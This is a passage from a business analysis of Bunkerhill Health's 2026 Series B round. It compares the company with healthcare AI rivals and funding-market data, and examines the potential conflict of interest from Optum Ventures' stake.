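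Revenue of $10 million would more than cover the upper salary estimate of $7.4 million, so the Series B money could go mostly to growth. With revenue of $4 million, Bunkerhill might need some of the Series B money to pay its existing staff.

Staffing could limit that growth. Standout counts seven engineers at the company. If all 15 health systems eventually had as many agents as UTMB, Bunkerhill would have 330 to support, or about 47 per engineer. Shared parts would make that easier, but a change in one hospital's record system could still break agents there that work everywhere else. Bunkerhill will need to hire more engineers or get hospitals to build and maintain more of the agents themselves.

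### A small round beside its competitors'

Qualified Health raised five times as much as Bunkerhill in its own Series B. Pennic (2026) reports in *Qualified Health Secures $125M to Expand Enterprise AI Platform for Health Systems* that the company serves more than 16 health systems, about as many as Bunkerhill, and has more than 500,000 users. The user count probably includes many people who have access to the platform but rarely use it.

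Three younger companies also raised money for healthcare AI in 2026. Prosper AI automates scheduling, insurance checks and billing. Confido Health does similar work for outpatient practices and handles prior authorization, according to AlleyWatch's *Confido Health Raises $12.5M to Expand CareOS* (2026). Knit Health is building a "world model" for health systems, which usually means AI that predicts how something will respond to a change. Pifer Parduhn reported its funding in *Knit Health CEO on the AI startup building healthcare’s connective tissue* (2026).

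| Company | Round | Month in 2026 | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Health | $125 million Series B | March | More than 16 health systems |
| Prosper AI | $30 million Series A | June | 150,000 providers |
| Bunkerhill Health | $25 million Series B | July | 15 health systems |
| Confido Health | $12.5 million extension of its Series A | October | About 3,200 providers |
| Knit Health | $35 million Series A | November | Not given |

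Prosper AI and Knit Health each raised more in a Series A than Bunkerhill did in a Series B. Prosper AI also reported fivefold revenue growth in six months, which would be 25-fold over a year at the same rate. So Bunkerhill's growth is impressive but not unique among companies of this kind. Prosper AI also works through technology companies that serve many practices, so having 47 times as many providers as Confido Health doesn't make it 47 times as large.

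Bunkerhill's round looks more typical in the wider market. Rock Health puts the median American digital health deal at $14 million in the first half of 2026, while the average for the first nine months was $31 million. Bunkerhill's $25 million falls between them. The average is much higher because a few companies raised very large sums. In the first half, 20 of the 244 deals brought in 45% of the money.

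CB Insights counted 228 digital health deals worldwide in the second quarter, the fewest in more than a decade, and $5.7 billion in funding, down 24% from the first quarter (Pennic, 2026, *CB Insights Q2 2026 State of Digital Health Report*). Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, received $2.1 billion of that. Rock Health's figure for American funding also fell 24%, from $4.2 billion to $3.2 billion, but its half-year total was still $1 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. Funding partly recovered to $3.7 billion in the third quarter.

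A Series B had become harder to raise. Fierce Healthcare's *Digital health leans on unlabeled rounds as front-runners mop up funds* reports that only 30 digital health companies announced one in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 60 a year previously. That is a pace of 40 a year, so the drop was closer to a third than to the half the article describes. Companies were also typically waiting 27 months between their Series A and Series B. Bunkerhill waited at least 30 months, which fits with a company that had to change its product before its sales took off.

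AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, after Bunkerhill had received its funding. Knit Health still announced $35 million in funding in November, though its investors may have agreed to the deal before the worst of the decline. If shares keep falling, Bunkerhill may find it harder to raise its next round. A hospital signing a long contract should ask how many months of spending the company can cover.

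### Aidoc and the large AI companies

Bunkerhill is strongest in imaging, but Aidoc has far more money to compete there. The company is best known for software that flags urgent findings for radiologists, and Rock Health reports that Aidoc raised $150 million twice in less than a year. Together, those two rounds are more than five times Bunkerhill's total funding.

Bunkerhill's advantage over an imaging company is that it can help with work that doesn't start with a scan, such as ranking kidney referrals or preparing insurance requests. A hospital has little reason to choose Carebricks if it wants only the best detection of urgent findings, but more reason if it wants a calcium score, a referral and a check on whether the patient turned up.

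Anthropic and OpenAI have a different advantage, because they make the kind of language models that companies like Bunkerhill depend on. Rock Health says both have built life sciences teams and send engineers to work inside customers' organisations. Bunkerhill builds its agents in a similar way. For now, the labs' life sciences work doesn't compete directly with every hospital agent, and a hospital would still need someone to connect a model to its records and supply FDA-cleared measurements.

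Qualified Health, Bunkerhill's closest competitor, uses Anthropic's Claude models, and a fund that Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic took part in Qualified Health's round. Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, has an interest in that company, so he could profit even if the large AI companies took some of Bunkerhill's business.

Microsoft has so far taken a different approach by launching Copilot Health, which connects to Apple Health, Oura rings and 50,000 health record systems, according to a headline from Pennic's outlet, HIT Consultant. Those connections suggest that the product is mainly for people who want to understand their own health data. Although Microsoft can reach far more people than Bunkerhill, an assistant for patients can't reorder a hospital's waiting list.

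Better models help all these companies, including Bunkerhill, which could swap a new one into Carebricks. The model therefore gives Bunkerhill little protection from competitors. Rock Health argues that technical advantages have become harder to keep across the sector as AI gets easier to build with. If Khosla is right that technology was never the bottleneck, Bunkerhill has to stay ahead on clearances, hospital relationships and proof that its agents work. It has the clearances and relationships, but has published very little proof.

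### An insurer's parent among the shareholders

Optum Ventures could be a useful investor for Bunkerhill. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and sells billing services to hospitals, so people there know what insurers look for in a request and why they refuse one. Optum could also introduce Bunkerhill to customers. Neither company has disclosed how Optum Ventures helps Bunkerhill, how large its stake is, or whether it has a board seat.

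Optum has a conflict because its shares in Bunkerhill become more valuable if the startup's agents sell well, but those agents can cost Optum's sister company, UnitedHealthcare, money. A prior authorization agent might win approval for treatments that the insurer would otherwise have refused, and UTMB's documentation agent led to higher bills.

Some invented figures show how these interests compare. Suppose Optum Ventures owns 5% of Bunkerhill, and investors value the company at ten times its revenue. A new hospital customer paying $667,000 a year would add about $6.7 million to the company's value and $333,000 to the value of Optum's stake. If that hospital's billing agent brought in an extra $3 million a year and UnitedHealthcare paid a tenth of it, the insurer would lose $300,000 a year, and within two years its losses would exceed Optum's gain.

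Both sums are tiny for a group with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, so UnitedHealth has little reason to interfere with Bunkerhill's product. There is no public evidence that it has. Interfering would also be risky, because hospitals would drop an agent they suspected of favoring one insurer.

Information is a more realistic worry. Across 15 health systems, Bunkerhill could learn which wording gets a request approved, which refusals hospitals usually appeal, and which they let go. An insurer could use that knowledge to tighten its rules where hospitals rarely appeal. Owning shares doesn't give Optum a right to patients' records, but summaries without names, which privacy law restricts much less, could be just as useful for this purpose.

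A hospital can deal with most of this in its contract. It could forbid Bunkerhill from sharing the hospital's authorization and billing data with any investor, even in summary form, and require the company to disclose any board seat or observer that Optum has. It could also compare each insurer's approval rate before and after the agent goes live. If approval rates rose by ten percentage points at every insurer except UnitedHealthcare, the most likely reason would be a difference in UnitedHealthcare's own rules, but the hospital would know which insurer to investigate.

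### Since the July announcement

Bunkerhill appears to have announced no new customers, FDA clearances, clinical studies, senior hires or funding between the July release and early December 2026. Five months without news isn't unusual for a company with about 30 employees, and hospitals often take longer than that to approve a purchase. But the FDA cleared six of the company's algorithms between April 2025 and March 2026, and the company has announced no clearances since. It also went 17 months without one after iCAC, so the current gap may mean only that its engineers are busy with the agents the investors funded.
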